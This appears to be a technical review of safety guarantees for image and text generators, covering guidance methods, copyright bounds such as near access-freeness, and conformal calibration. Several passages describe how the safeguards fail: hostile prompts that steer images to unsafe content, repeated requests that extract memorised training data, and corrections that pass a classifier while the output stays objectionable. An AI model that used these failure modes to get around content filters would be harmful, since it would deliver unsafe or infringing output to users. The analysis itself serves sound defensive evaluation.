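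In practice, the software has to estimate almost every term. The pretrained network supplies the overall average. The software estimates the unsafe average with a weighted mean of stored examples, 515 pictures in the nudity tests and 3,000 in the broader tests on inappropriate content. Calculating β* exactly would require a comparison with all the safe training data, which may contain billions of pictures, so Kim and colleagues instead measure how similar the noisy image is to the stored examples and multiply the result by a constant that they tune by hand. When they combine the method with text-based guidance, they also set the correction to zero if the similarity falls below a threshold. They apply the correction only early in generation, because it damages details later.

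*Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors, describes a further shortcut in the image experiments. The theory requires a measure of similarity that changes with the noise level, but the software uses one of fixed width. As a result, an unsafe picture that looks like none of the stored examples gets almost no correction. Kim and colleagues found that adding examples improved the results.

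The tuned constant also matters. In a two-dimensional test with known safe and unsafe regions, samples avoided the unsafe region when the strength was exactly β*. At half that strength, some samples were still unsafe, and at double the strength, samples also avoided nearby safe points. Nobody knows β* for a real model, so nobody can tell which of these cases applies.

The theorem also does not cover how the correction interacts with the prompt. In text-to-image generation, the software corrects the unprompted prediction and then adds the prompt's effect, multiplied by the guidance scale. The split into safe and unsafe pictures does not apply to the prompt's effect, so a hostile prompt can still move the image towards unsafe content.

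Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the safe denoiser "ensures its final samples are away from the area to be negated". This is true of the exact formula but not of the version they implemented. In their tests with prompts from the MMA-Diffusion attack, a detector still flagged 46.9% of images as nude with the best combination.

### Safety-Guided Flow and the early window

Safety-Guided Flow also pushes images away from stored unsafe examples, and its theory is about timing. Kim, Kim and Park define a quantity E that grows as the predicted image moves away from the examples, and the software moves the image in the direction that increases E. They show that Safe Denoiser, as implemented, pushes in the same direction and differs only in strength.

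Their theorem brings in a barrier function h, which describes the true safe set and which the software never calculates. Let s run from 0 for noise to 1 for the finished image, and let β(s) be the strength of the push. The theorem makes two assumptions about a layer around the boundary of the safe set, where h lies between −δ and δ. In this layer, the push has to raise h at a rate of at least μ for each unit of strength. The model's own movement may change h at a rate of at most L times the absolute value of h. If L is constant, the image is safe by a margin of δ at a deadline s_c whenever

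e^(L·s_c) · h(start) + μ · ∫ e^(L·(s_c − s)) · β(s) ds ≥ δ

with the integral running from 0 to s_c. The exponential factor inside the integral is larger for small s, so a given amount of pushing counts for more if it comes early. Kim and colleagues conclude that guidance should be strong in an early window and then stop.

The proof supports this only on the unsafe side of the boundary. There, the model's own movement can drive the image deeper into the unsafe set, and faster the deeper the image already is, so an early push prevents more harm. On the safe side, the same assumption allows the model to carry the image back towards the boundary, but the proof wrongly treats h as if it could only grow on that side.

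A counterexample shows that the theorem fails as stated. Suppose h starts at 0.6, the required margin δ is 1, there is no push, and e^(L·s_c) is 2. The left side of the condition is then 1.2, so the theorem guarantees a margin of at least 1. But the assumptions also allow h to halve by the deadline, which leaves a margin of 0.3. On the safe side, late pushes in fact help more in the worst case, because a margin gained early has longer to decay. The assumptions also cover only the layer around the boundary, and the starting noise may lie far outside it.

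Even a repaired theorem would apply to a real model only if its assumptions held for that model. Kim and colleagues call the limit on the model's own movement "a strong assumption". They defend it by saying that an image near the boundary must be almost finished, and that the model makes only small changes at that stage. But in their experiments the guidance works best in roughly the first fifth to two fifths of generation, when most of the denoising is still to come. They also name the other assumption as a limitation. The push points away from the stored examples, and that direction isn't guaranteed to lead out of a kind of unsafe content that the examples don't include.

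Switching the guidance off after the deadline requires one more assumption, that the unguided model never leaves the safe set again. Gadginmath and colleagues ran a test that bears on this. Using the window patch and a single random seed, they stopped their corrections at different points:

| Corrections stop with this share of the time left | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% | Window intact |
| 30% | Fine lines in the glass lost |
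| 60% | Dark frame remains, most of the content gone |
| 90% | A headboard instead of a window |

An early window was clearly not enough for this constraint. In *Safety-Guided Flow*, by contrast, Kim and colleagues kept the total guidance strength constant and varied when it was applied. Attack prompts for nudity succeeded least often when all of the guidance was applied early.

The two findings are compatible. Whether a picture shows a naked figure probably depends on the composition, which the model settles early, while an exact copy of a window depends on details that it adds late. If so, an early window may work better against nudity than against unsafe content that consists of small details, such as a hate symbol on a badge, though neither experiment tested this.

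### Changing the encoded prompt instead of the image

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, apply the correction to the encoded prompt. Their method, STG, needs a safety function g that scores finished pictures. At each step where it intervenes, the software previews the finished picture and calculates how g would respond to a small change in the encoded prompt c. It then moves c in the direction that raises g:

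c(new) = c + ρ · (gradient of g with respect to c)

The theorem on STG shows that the new denoising direction equals the original one plus a guidance term and an error of order ρ². The guidance term depends on how well the direction that raises safety aligns with the direction that makes the current image more likely for the prompt. This helps explain why STG tends to produce plausible pictures.

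The theorem sets no limit on how often the output is unsafe. It also gives little information about the size of the error in practice. For very small ρ, halving ρ divides the error by about four, but the experiments used values such as 0.5 and 2, and the theorem doesn't show that these are small enough for this to hold.

The software adds another approximation. It scores the average of all the finished pictures that could still result from the current noisy image, when it should average their safety scores. Suppose a pixel will end at either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the safety score is 1 − x². Both outcomes score 0, but their average is x = 0, which scores 1. Similarly, a blurred preview halfway between two unsafe pictures can look harmless.

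Finally, g is a detector. Na and colleagues use NudeNet's confidence scores for nudity and a CLIP score against a text about violence. In a two-dimensional example, they show that STG copes with a badly scaled g. When they distorted the safety function but kept the order from less safe to safer, STG's samples stayed closer to the correct distribution than samples from a method that applies g to the image directly. This is useful because detector scores are rarely true probabilities. But the example does not cover a detector that gets the order wrong by rating an unsafe picture as safer than a safe one.

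### Projection, and a classifier in place of a formula

For some constraints, the latent-space problem has a simple workaround. In *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025) decode the latent during generation, measure how far the decoded picture is from meeting the constraint, and adjust the latent until the violation is small. After the final decoding, they can also project the picture, replacing it with the nearest picture that meets the constraint.

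The theorem guarantees that the output meets any convex constraint, meaning one where every mixture of two pictures that meet it also meets it. The guarantee comes entirely from the final projection, which by definition returns only pictures that meet the constraint. The earlier adjustments make the result look better but aren't needed for the proof.

In one experiment, Zampini and colleagues generated microscope images of a material with a given porosity, which meant that an exact number of pixels had to be dark. This constraint isn't convex, though they describe it that way. Only values below zero count as dark, so the two-pixel images (−1, 1) and (1, −1) each have one dark pixel, but their average, (0, 0), has none. The guarantee still holds, because sorting the pixels by brightness shows which ones to change.

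Gadginmath and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for latent models, with rough guidance in latent space followed by an exact correction of the pixels. However, projection can make a picture look bad, because the picture that meets the constraint and is nearest in pixel values need not look realistic. When Gadginmath and colleagues used the scheme of Zampini and colleagues to darken the lower third of a bedroom picture, projecting at every step, the result looked like it had a strip of black tape across it.

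When nobody can write the constraint as a formula, Zampini and colleagues use a classifier as a surrogate. They fine-tuned a generator on pictures of the cartoon mice Mickey Mouse and Jerry (from *Tom and Jerry*) and treated Mickey as the protected character. A classifier told the two apart with just over 87% accuracy. If it detected Mickey early in generation, the software moved the picture towards features typical of Jerry, then let generation continue without further correction. The share of images showing Mickey fell from 33% to 10%.

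Zampini and colleagues' experiment does not support their claim that such corrections provide "statistical guarantees" within the classifier's confidence levels. They measured the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and it may be lower on pictures that the software has altered to satisfy the classifier. Generation also continues after the correction, so the classifier might reject the finished picture. A final projection cannot fix this, since nobody knows how to calculate the nearest picture without Mickey Mouse in it. The 10% is therefore a test result, and the convex theorem does not apply to it.

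### The missing function

All these proofs take the boundary between safe and unsafe as given. The boundary is h in the barrier method and g in STG, while Safe Denoiser assumes that someone has labelled every possible picture. If h were a detector, the barrier theorem would guarantee that the detector never flags an image, but it would not limit the unsafe images that the detector misses.

The share of missed images could even grow. Attackers try to fool a classifier by finding the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. The quadratic program solves nearly the same problem, because it finds the smallest correction that raises h. If h is a classifier, the corrected image may pass it and still be objectionable to a person. Gadginmath and colleagues describe a simpler failure, in which the filter never switched on, but a more sensitive classifier would not rule out the failure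 described here.

An operator could also get the same formal guarantee much more easily by running the detector on every finished image and withholding those it flags. Every image that reached a user would then satisfy h(x) ≥ 0. The barrier method has the practical advantage that users still receive an image, but it doesn't make the detector more reliable.

The proofs are most useful where a formula captures the whole requirement. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* presents another method for hard constraints, and it also deals with known physical constraints. Some requirements for images come close. An operator who wants to keep a generator from reproducing a particular photograph can define a distance from that photograph and require it to stay above a limit. But nobody has a comparable formula for nudity, violence or hatred, that is, a function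 h that is negative for exactly the images people would call unsafe.

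## A proven bound on copying and how it was challenged

Developers can assess one kind of harm, copying a protected picture, by comparing the generator with a second model that was not trained on the picture. This comparison doesn't require a function that identifies which images count as copies. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) used it to define near access-freeness and proved a bound on copying for every generator that meets the definition. The proof is correct, but a generator can meet the definition and still let users recover its training data exactly.

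### The definition and the bound

Let C be a protected work and p(y | x) the probability that the generator returns output y for prompt x. Let safe(y | x) be the same probability for a "safe" model, one trained without C. The generator is k-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt and every output,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(y | x)

The number k measures, in bits, how far the generator may depart from the safe model. At k = 0 the two are identical, and each additional bit doubles the permitted ratio.

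The bound follows in one step. Take all the outputs similar enough to C to count as copies and add up the inequality over them:

P_model(copy) ≤ 2ᵏ · P_safe(copy)

The inequality holds for any set of outputs, so applying it requires an estimate of P_safe(copy) but not an explicit list of copies. Vyas and colleagues expect this probability to be tiny, since a model that never saw C could reproduce it only by accident. They took the idea from American copyright law, under which a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar.

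Suppose k is 10 and the safe model would produce a copy once in a trillion images. Since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, the generator produces a copy at most about once in a billion images, which is a useful bound. If the safe model would produce a copy once in 500 images, the same k bounds the probability at about 2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

Vyas and colleagues also define a weaker version, which limits the average of the logarithm of the ratio instead of its largest value and so permits much more copying. Suppose the safe model copies C with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A generator that copies C in 1% of its outputs and otherwise imitates the safe model differs from it by just under 10 bits on average, so it satisfies a limit of 10. The strict version with k = 10 would limit the probability of copying C to 2⁻⁹⁹⁰. To get a similar bound from the average, Vyas and colleagues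 have to assume that the logarithm is rarely far from its average, which is not true of this generator.

### Building a generator that meets it

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would cost far too much. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models was trained without it. The combined generator gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to one.

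For example, suppose each model produces its own memorised picture half the time, and both assign the same probabilities to all other pictures. The combined generator produces neither memorised picture, because each has zero probability under one of the models. Every other picture becomes twice as likely as under either model alone, so k is 1.

This calculation is difficult for large networks, so a second method draws images from an ordinary model trained on all the data. It discards any image that is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under that model as under either of the half-data models. Vyas and colleagues tried this on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. To stand in for copyrighted works, they added many copies of two other pictures, which together made up about 2% of the training data. With a threshold of k = 500 bits, the filter discarded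 3.5% of the images. A sample of 2,000 images that passed the filter contained no copies, whereas the unfiltered model would have produced about 70.

Discarding images raises the probability of the rest slightly, so the final k was just under 501. Vyas and colleagues estimate the safe model's chance of generating a particular picture exactly at about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, which limits the generator's chance to about 2⁻⁷¹⁷⁹. This covers only exact copies, but a court would also object to a picture with slightly different colours. If each of the 3,072 colour values may be off by up to two levels out of 256, there are about 2⁷¹³³ such pictures. Even if each were as likely as the original, the bound on the chance of generating any of them would be about 2⁻⁴⁶. If the values may be off by up to three levels, the same calculation gives a number far above 1. The calculation is pessimistic, because most of these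 variants are grainy and therefore less likely, but it shows how much the bound depends on what counts as a copy.

The construction also assumes that each work appears in only a few training items. If a work can appear in up to m items, the developers must split the training data into m + 1 parts to be sure that one part lacks it. A famous photograph may appear on thousands of web pages, so they would need thousands of parts, each too small to train a good model.

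### Prompts and repeated requests

Vyas and colleagues pointed out one gap themselves. If a prompt contains the whole text of a work and asks the model to print it, the safe model will copy it too, so P_safe(copy) is close to 1 and the bound does not limit copying in this case. They consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor when a user pastes copyrighted text into it.

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, found a case that is harder to excuse, because the prompt describes only the ideas in a work, which copyright does not protect. Suppose the training method stores a table that links each such description to the matching work. The half-data model that saw the work then returns it with certainty, while the other half-data model gives it a tiny probability, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The combined generator takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescales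 the results. Every output except the copy gets zero, so the generator returns the copy every time.

This is consistent with the theorem, because k depends on the prompt in the combined generator. For this prompt k is 1,000, so the bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1.

Requiring the same small k for all prompts rules this case out, but the bound still applies to each generation separately, and the risk grows with the number of requests. Cohen proves that even a very small k does not prevent a user from reconstructing the entire training set. In the proof, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss. With k = 0.1, the bound allows the generator to favour one side with a probability of 53.6%, which is enough to encode one bit of the training data per prompt. A user can recover a bit with 99.9% reliability from about 2,000 requests, and can eventually recover them all, even though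 no single answer is a copy of anything.

Both of Cohen's generators are artificial, so they show what the definition permits but not how ordinary models behave. Some practical evidence comes from Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who attacked a text-to-image model protected by a variant of the filter and obtained copies through repeated requests. Cohen reports that the chance of a copy rose from 8.5% for a single request to 77% over a series of requests in one setting, and from 0.4% to 14% in another. Cohen considers the single-request rates more significant because an effective bound would have made them negligible.

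Cohen also criticises the attack model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker knows and wants. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the protected work and is trying to reproduce it. Such a person could give the work to the model and ask for it back, and the copying would be the user's fault. The experiments avoid this problem because the prompts were a few words long and contained nothing that copyright protects. However, Li and colleagues fixed the share of images that the filter lets through instead of fixing the threshold, so the original theorem does not directly apply to the system they attacked. Cohen nevertheless regards the results as strong evidence against the filter.

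A proof can thus be correct even though its definition doesn't capture the harm. Near access-freeness limits the probability that a single answer contains a copy, relative to the probability for another model. A rights holder objects to somebody obtaining a copy at all, regardless of how many answers it took or what the other model would have produced.

### What copyright law protects

Legal scholars objected to the definition on different grounds. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because the law allows, and even encourages, new works that draw on old ones. Anyone may use ideas, facts and works whose copyright has expired, and American law permits some copying of protected expression as fair use, for instance in parody. A generator can also fail the test without copying anything.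 If it always returns the same wholly original picture, and the safe models would hardly ever produce that picture, the ratio of the two probabilities is enormous.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues illustrate excessive leniency with Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A generator trained on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright without ever having seen her photograph. A safe model trained on everything except the photograph could infringe in the same way, so comparing the two models would not reveal the problem. They conclude that no yes-or-no computation can settle infringement, although measurements could help courts apply vague standards such as originality.

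Cohen accepts these points but thinks they refute a claim nobody made. A mathematical condition can be useful without reproducing copyright law, as long as it is sufficient to prevent infringement. Excessive strictness is a drawback, but a condition that is too lenient fails because it allows infringement. Cohen also concedes an objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Any protection from near access-freeness therefore comes from making similar outputs rare, not from the comparison with a model that had no access.

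The bound also leaves open whether the model itself is an illegal copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that courts disagree. A Munich court held in November 2025 that memorised song lyrics in ChatGPT's model were a copy, while an English court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The Munich decision is under appeal. American courts have not decided the question, and Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model protected by their method may contain a full description of its training data, so a company could satisfy the bound and still lose such a case.

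In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) prefer evaluating outputs, as near access-freeness does, but they explain that the scope of protection varies. A standard product photograph is protected only against near-identical copies, while a well-developed fictional character is protected across stories and formats. The bound is unlikely to help with a popular character, because countless different pictures would infringe and so many training items show the character that a safe model is hard to build.

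### Cohen's blameless user

Cohen's own definition is meant to protect only users who do not cause the copying themselves, because someone determined enough can make any model copy. Cohen defines these users by borrowing the idea of a clean room from reverse engineering, where a team receives a product's specifications but never sees the product, so that any resemblance is independent.

The definition considers the same user working with a model trained on the same data minus one protected work and everything derived from it. The user is β-blameless if, whichever work is left out, they have at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to that work or to any protected work that the training data never drew on. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work with the real model. Both probabilities apply to what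 the user finally produces after any number of prompts, so the definition also covers copying through repeated requests, which had been a gap.

Cohen then proves that a training method is clean under two conditions. One is differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one training item changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The other is a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any protected work. If the data draw on N protected works, the guarantee is

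κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

Cohen illustrates this with ε = 5 and N = 200,000, but the paper's values for β are too optimistic. According to the paper, a novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of copying needs a β of about 10⁻¹⁵, and someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs about 10⁻⁶. Even with δ at zero, the formula requires about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the novelist and 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the toast writer. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The bound on copying is about 3% at 10⁻⁹, which is within the toast writer's limit, but about 30 at 10⁻⁶, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

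The assumptions are also hard to meet. Cohen calls a golden dataset large enough to train a foundation model from scratch "hopeless", but considers one with tens of thousands of items feasible, which would be enough to fine-tune an existing model. But if the existing model has memorised pictures from the web, those pictures are also in the imagined clean room, and under the definition a user who receives one is to blame.

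Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid copying works they know, except that they seem to do so every day. For disputes, Cohen therefore proposes that the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training set, which experts could check by inspecting the data.

### The same comparison for unsafe images

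Vyas and colleagues' inequality holds for any set of outputs, so it also holds for unsafe images, with a model trained only on harmless pictures as the safe model. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses near access-freeness to keep a large language model close to a small one trained on openly licensed text, and suggests that the same mechanism could enforce safety restrictions.

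The bound is weaker for unsafe images than for copies because P_safe is much larger for them. A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a particular photograph by accident, but one that has learned from pictures of swimmers and statues may well draw a naked figure. If the safe model does so in 1% of images for some prompt, the bound is 32% when k is 5, and it exceeds 100% when k is 7, so it guarantees nothing. In Vyas and colleagues' diffusion experiment, k was about 501, so the bound would fall below 100% only if the safe model's unsafe rate were below about 2⁻⁵⁰¹.

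## Statistical bounds obtained by calibration

To calibrate a safety control, an operator collects prompts, has people label the resulting images, and makes the control just strict enough to meet a target failure rate. If later prompts come from the same source as the labelled ones, a short proof gives an upper bound on the average risk. The proof doesn't depend on how the generator works, so it applies to any model. Calibration also doesn't require a formula for the unsafe set, as the barrier method does, or a second model that is almost never unsafe, as the copying bound does.

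### Choosing a setting

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the general method. It requires a parameter, λ, that makes the system more cautious as it increases. In an image generator, λ could be the strength of safety guidance or the strictness of a detector that withholds suspicious images. The method also requires a calibration set of n prompts, with a label for the image that each prompt produces at each value of λ.

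Let k be the number of unsafe images in the calibration set at a given setting, and α the highest acceptable risk. The operator picks the lowest setting at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen case as if it were unsafe. Suppose n is 999 and the operator wants 99% of images to be safe, so α is 1%. The left side must be at most 10/1,000, which allows at most 9 unsafe images. With invented counts, the choice looks like this:

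| Setting λ | Unsafe images out of 999 | (k + 1) / 1,000 | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 3.2% | No |
| 2 | 10 | 1.1% | No |
| 3 | 9 | 1.0% | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 0.3% | Yes |

The operator picks setting 3. A target of 99.9% is much harder to meet. Even with no unsafe images, 1/(n + 1) is at most 0.1% only if n, the number of cases, is at least 999. One unsafe image raises that minimum to 1,999.

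If no setting passes, the system uses the most cautious one, and the proof requires that this setting never fail. A setting that withholds every image meets this requirement, but the strongest guidance preset usually does not.

### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent random draws from the same stream of requests are exchangeable.

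Someone who saw all 1,000 cases, the 999 labelled ones and the new one, could pick the lowest setting at which at most 10 of the images are unsafe, without knowing which case is new. Each case is equally likely to be the new one, so at this setting the new image is unsafe with a probability of at most 10 in 1,000. The operator sees only the 999 labelled cases and picks a setting at which at most 9 of their images are unsafe. Adding the new image brings the total to at most 10, so the operator's setting is at least as cautious as the one picked from all 1,000 cases. If extra caution never turns a safe image into an unsafe one, the new image is unsafe with a probability of at most 1% at the operator's setting too.

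This probability is an average over calibration sets as well as prompts, and an operator usually has only one calibration set. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical model misses in pictures of the gut, using 1,000 pictures for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

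In the example with 999 prompts, too, if the operator can adjust the dial finely, the true risk at the chosen setting is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and above roughly 1.6% for 5% of them. An operator who wants 95% confidence that one fixed setting has a risk of at most 1% can instead use an exact binomial bound, which allows at most 4 unsafe images out of 999.

### When more caution makes an image worse

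Tightening a control that only withholds images can never turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one. But Yu and Moon found that strong guidance sometimes produced a different image that was just as unsafe, so some prompts may be safe at a weak guidance setting and unsafe at a stronger one.

Without the assumption that a more cautious setting never increases the risk, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the risk can come arbitrarily close to 100%, whatever the limit. For example, suppose there are 9 calibration prompts and the limit is 10%, so the rule accepts only settings with no failures on those prompts. The safety control has 10,000 unrelated settings, and each one fails on a random half of all prompts. About 20 settings will pass by luck. If the operator picks one of them, the next image has a 50% chance of being unsafe.

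Real guidance is much more orderly than this, since unsafe rates generally fall as strength rises. Operators can also restore the guarantee by counting a prompt as a failure at a given setting if its image is unsafe at that setting or any stricter one. However, a prompt that fails at the strictest setting then counts as a failure at every setting. If 2% of the calibration prompts fail at the strictest setting, no guidance setting can meet a 1% limit, and the system has to withhold images.

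### Conf-Gen and its weaker assumptions

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) adapts conformal risk control to generative models. It replaces the loss, which should be small, with an admissibility score A, which should be large. The operator picks the lowest setting at which the average score in the calibration set is at least γ · (n + 1)/n. The expected score of the next output is then at least γ. If scores are either 0 or 1, this is the same rule as before.

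The framework drops several restrictions. The output can be a single image or a sequence of answers, while the earlier method dealt with sets of possible labels. The scores can come from human judgement, so no function is needed to compute them. The dial can have a finite list of settings or no upper limit.

The most important change is that more caution may make some individual images worse, provided that it doesn't make images worse on average. This average has to take into account both the setting the operator picked and the setting the rule would pick if the new case were included. An ordinary average over all prompts is not enough. In the lottery, every setting has the same average failure rate of 50%, so more caution never hurts on that average, yet the guarantee fails.

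### The experiment with memorised images

Stable Diffusion v1.5 reproduces some of its training pictures almost exactly when given certain prompts. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used calibration to decide how much to change such a prompt. Their software replaces one token at a time, starting with those that contribute most to the memorisation, and generates an image from each version. A language model writes the replacements so that the prompt still makes sense.

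The software returns the first image whose guidance term is below the threshold set by the dial. This term is the difference between the prompted and unprompted noise predictions, and it tends to be large when a model is reproducing a memorised picture.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues took their images from a published list of memorised images. After removing dead links and duplicates, they had 52, which they split into 26 for calibration and 26 for testing. Each generated image received ratings from ten of the 40 people they had recruited online. The raters could choose "bad" (a copy or near-copy), "medium" (too different from the original) or "good" (similar in content and style but not a copy). The score was the share of raters who answered "good" or "medium".

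The test images met the guarantee. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found a few small dips below the target across all their experiments, which they attribute to the limited size of the test sets. They also report that many of the returned images were "good", so the system did not meet its target merely by returning unrelated pictures. However, the test used only 26 images, and at a target of 90%, chance alone can shift the average of that many images by about six percentage points.

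The theorem bounds the expected share of raters who would say the returned image is not memorised. It does not directly bound the share of images that are copies. A target of 90% could be met with one rater in ten objecting to every image, or with one image in ten being a copy that all ten raters recognise. The raters compared each image with only one original, so they could have missed a copy of another training picture. The average also covers only prompts for pictures the model is known to have memorised.

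The size of the calibration set also limits the target. With 26 images, even unanimous approval supports a γ of at most 26/27, or about 96%. A 99% target would need at least 99 images.

### What it means to abstain

A system can abstain, returning no image, if no ordinary setting reaches the target. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest this to satisfy the requirement that the most cautious setting always meet the target. In the image experiment, the most cautious setting instead returns the image from the last prompt, in which every token has changed. The guarantee therefore assumes that, for every picture, at least a share γ of raters would accept this image. This is plausible, but 26 calibration pictures cannot prove it for all others.

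The paper allows abstaining to score γ or higher. A score of exactly γ can break the guarantee because abstaining may then score lower than an acceptable image, so more caution can reduce the expected score. Suppose the target γ is 50%, there is one calibration case and one setting besides abstaining, and each image has a 25% chance of being acceptable. The system returns images only if the calibration image was acceptable and abstains otherwise. The expected score is 0.75 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.25, or about 44%, which is below the target. Giving abstention the highest possible score avoids the problem.

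Counting a withheld image as safe is reasonable when bounding the rate of unsafe content, but the bound then applies to requests rather than to the images that users receive. For example, if a system withholds 95% of its images and 1% of all requests lead to the delivery of an unsafe one, 20% of the delivered images are unsafe.

### Certificates that depend on a detector

*SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) bounds failure rates among the images that a system returns. The paper is about industrial inspection, not harmful content. Factories may use software to sharpen a microscope picture before a detector looks for defects, but sharpening can hide a real defect or make the detector report a false one. The system returns the raw picture, returns one of five processed versions, or sends the case to a person.

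Yang and Wang count two kinds of failure, in which the detector either finds less than 25% of the pixels in a defect or flags more than 0.2% of the clean pixels. They call the certificates "detector-relative" because either a weak detector or bad processing can cause a failure, and a false alarm does not prove that the processing invented anything.

Certification uses one set of pictures to train the selection scores, a second to decide which cases go to a person, and a third to count how often the detector loses a defect or flags too much. The exact upper bounds calculated from these two counts must both be at most 15%, with a combined error probability of at most 10%. In one training run, the detector lost the defect in 14 of 158 returned pictures with defects and flagged too much in 12 of all 169 returned pictures. The upper bounds were 13.5% and 11.3%, so the system passed. In another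 run, the detector flagged too much in 15 of 133 returned pictures. The upper bound for this failure was 16.8%, so the system failed.

One of five training runs passed. Bicubic interpolation, a simple fixed method, passed in three of five, so choosing a method for each picture did not help here. Yang and Wang warn against deploying whichever run passes. If each of five runs has up to a 10% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passes wrongly could be as high as 50%.

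*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) offers a solution to this problem for language models. It divides the permitted error probability among all the settings to be tested, so that with high probability every setting that passes meets the limit. An operator can then choose any setting that passes. This requires fairly little extra testing. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, a setting tested alone needs 299 cases without a failure, while each of five settings tested together needs 459.

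In their system, a guardrail model, a classifier for harmful text, scores the answer after each claim as the language model writes it. If the score is too high, the system deletes the last claim and generates another. The same guardrail is used to measure the risk, which is one minus the probability it assigns to "safe". Kang and colleagues added attack strings to two collections of harmful requests. In tests on these requests, the risk stayed below the 10% limit for all certified settings.

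The proof of the theorem behind the certificates bounds the average risk across answers, although the theorem's wording seems to limit the risk of each answer. If one answer in ten has a risk of 1 and the others have a risk of 0, the average is 10%. An upper bound on that average could be 12%, yet 10% of answers would exceed it.

The design would carry over to images. The software could preview the picture during generation, return to an earlier step when a detector flags it, and draw new noise. An operator could test several guidance schedules the way Kang and colleagues test their settings. The bound on average risk would still apply, because it depends only on the scores of finished outputs.

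A second theorem, that the system draws from the model's original distribution with all flagged answers removed, would not carry over to image generators. It assumes that an answer with a harmful beginning is harmful, but a blurred preview can look unsafe and still become a harmless picture. The theorem is also false for text. Suppose half of the model's answers begin with claim A and half with claim B, and the guardrail flags half of the continuations after A but none after B. If the flagged answers were removed, a third of the remaining answers would begin with A. Kang and colleagues' system replaces only the last claim, so half of its answers still begin with A.

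### Finite-sample guarantees for other quantities

A statistical guarantee for an image generator may also concern something other than unsafe images. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) describes a method for steering a diffusion model without retraining it. At each step, the method generates several candidates and favours those predicted to lead to a low cost. It gives extra weight to the worst outcomes by using conditional value-at-risk, the average cost across a worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 20%.

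The main theorem limits how far the distribution of generated images can be from a target distribution. The target stays close to the original model but makes images less likely when the cost function rates them highly. Because the theorem assumes that the cost is bounded, every image the original model can produce, including any unsafe ones, remains possible under the target. A bound on the unsafe rate would therefore also require showing that unsafe images are rare under the target.

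The theorem guarantees a distance under 1% only if the software predicts future costs with a typical error below about 0.00002. This figure assumes that costs lie between 0 and 1, generation takes 50 steps, and the other settings match those of the paper's main synthetic experiment. The theorem also assumes exact resampling, while real software compares only a few candidates.

Liang and Yu tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.5, measuring how well the images compress and using a scoring model to rate how attractive they are. For the prompt "cat", the average compressibility score among the worst images was −123 without steering, −90 with ordinary steering and −78 with risk-averse steering. The corresponding aesthetic scores were 5.46, 5.52 and 5.53. These results show that the method can improve the worst outcomes for a given score, but neither score measures safety.

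An earlier method, *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), checks how text-to-image models handle random typing errors. It generates many misspelt versions of a prompt and uses CLIP scores to test whether each version's images match the original prompt less well than images from the correct spelling. It then calculates a lower bound on the share of misspellings that make no detectable difference, and stops as soon as the bound reaches a target.

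For one caption with errors in 10% of the words, Zhang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 met a target of 80% after 70 to 100 misspellings. These numbers look too low because, by the published formula, the margin of error at 95% confidence does not fall to 20 percentage points until the 146th misspelling. The model could not have met the target sooner, even with no failures.

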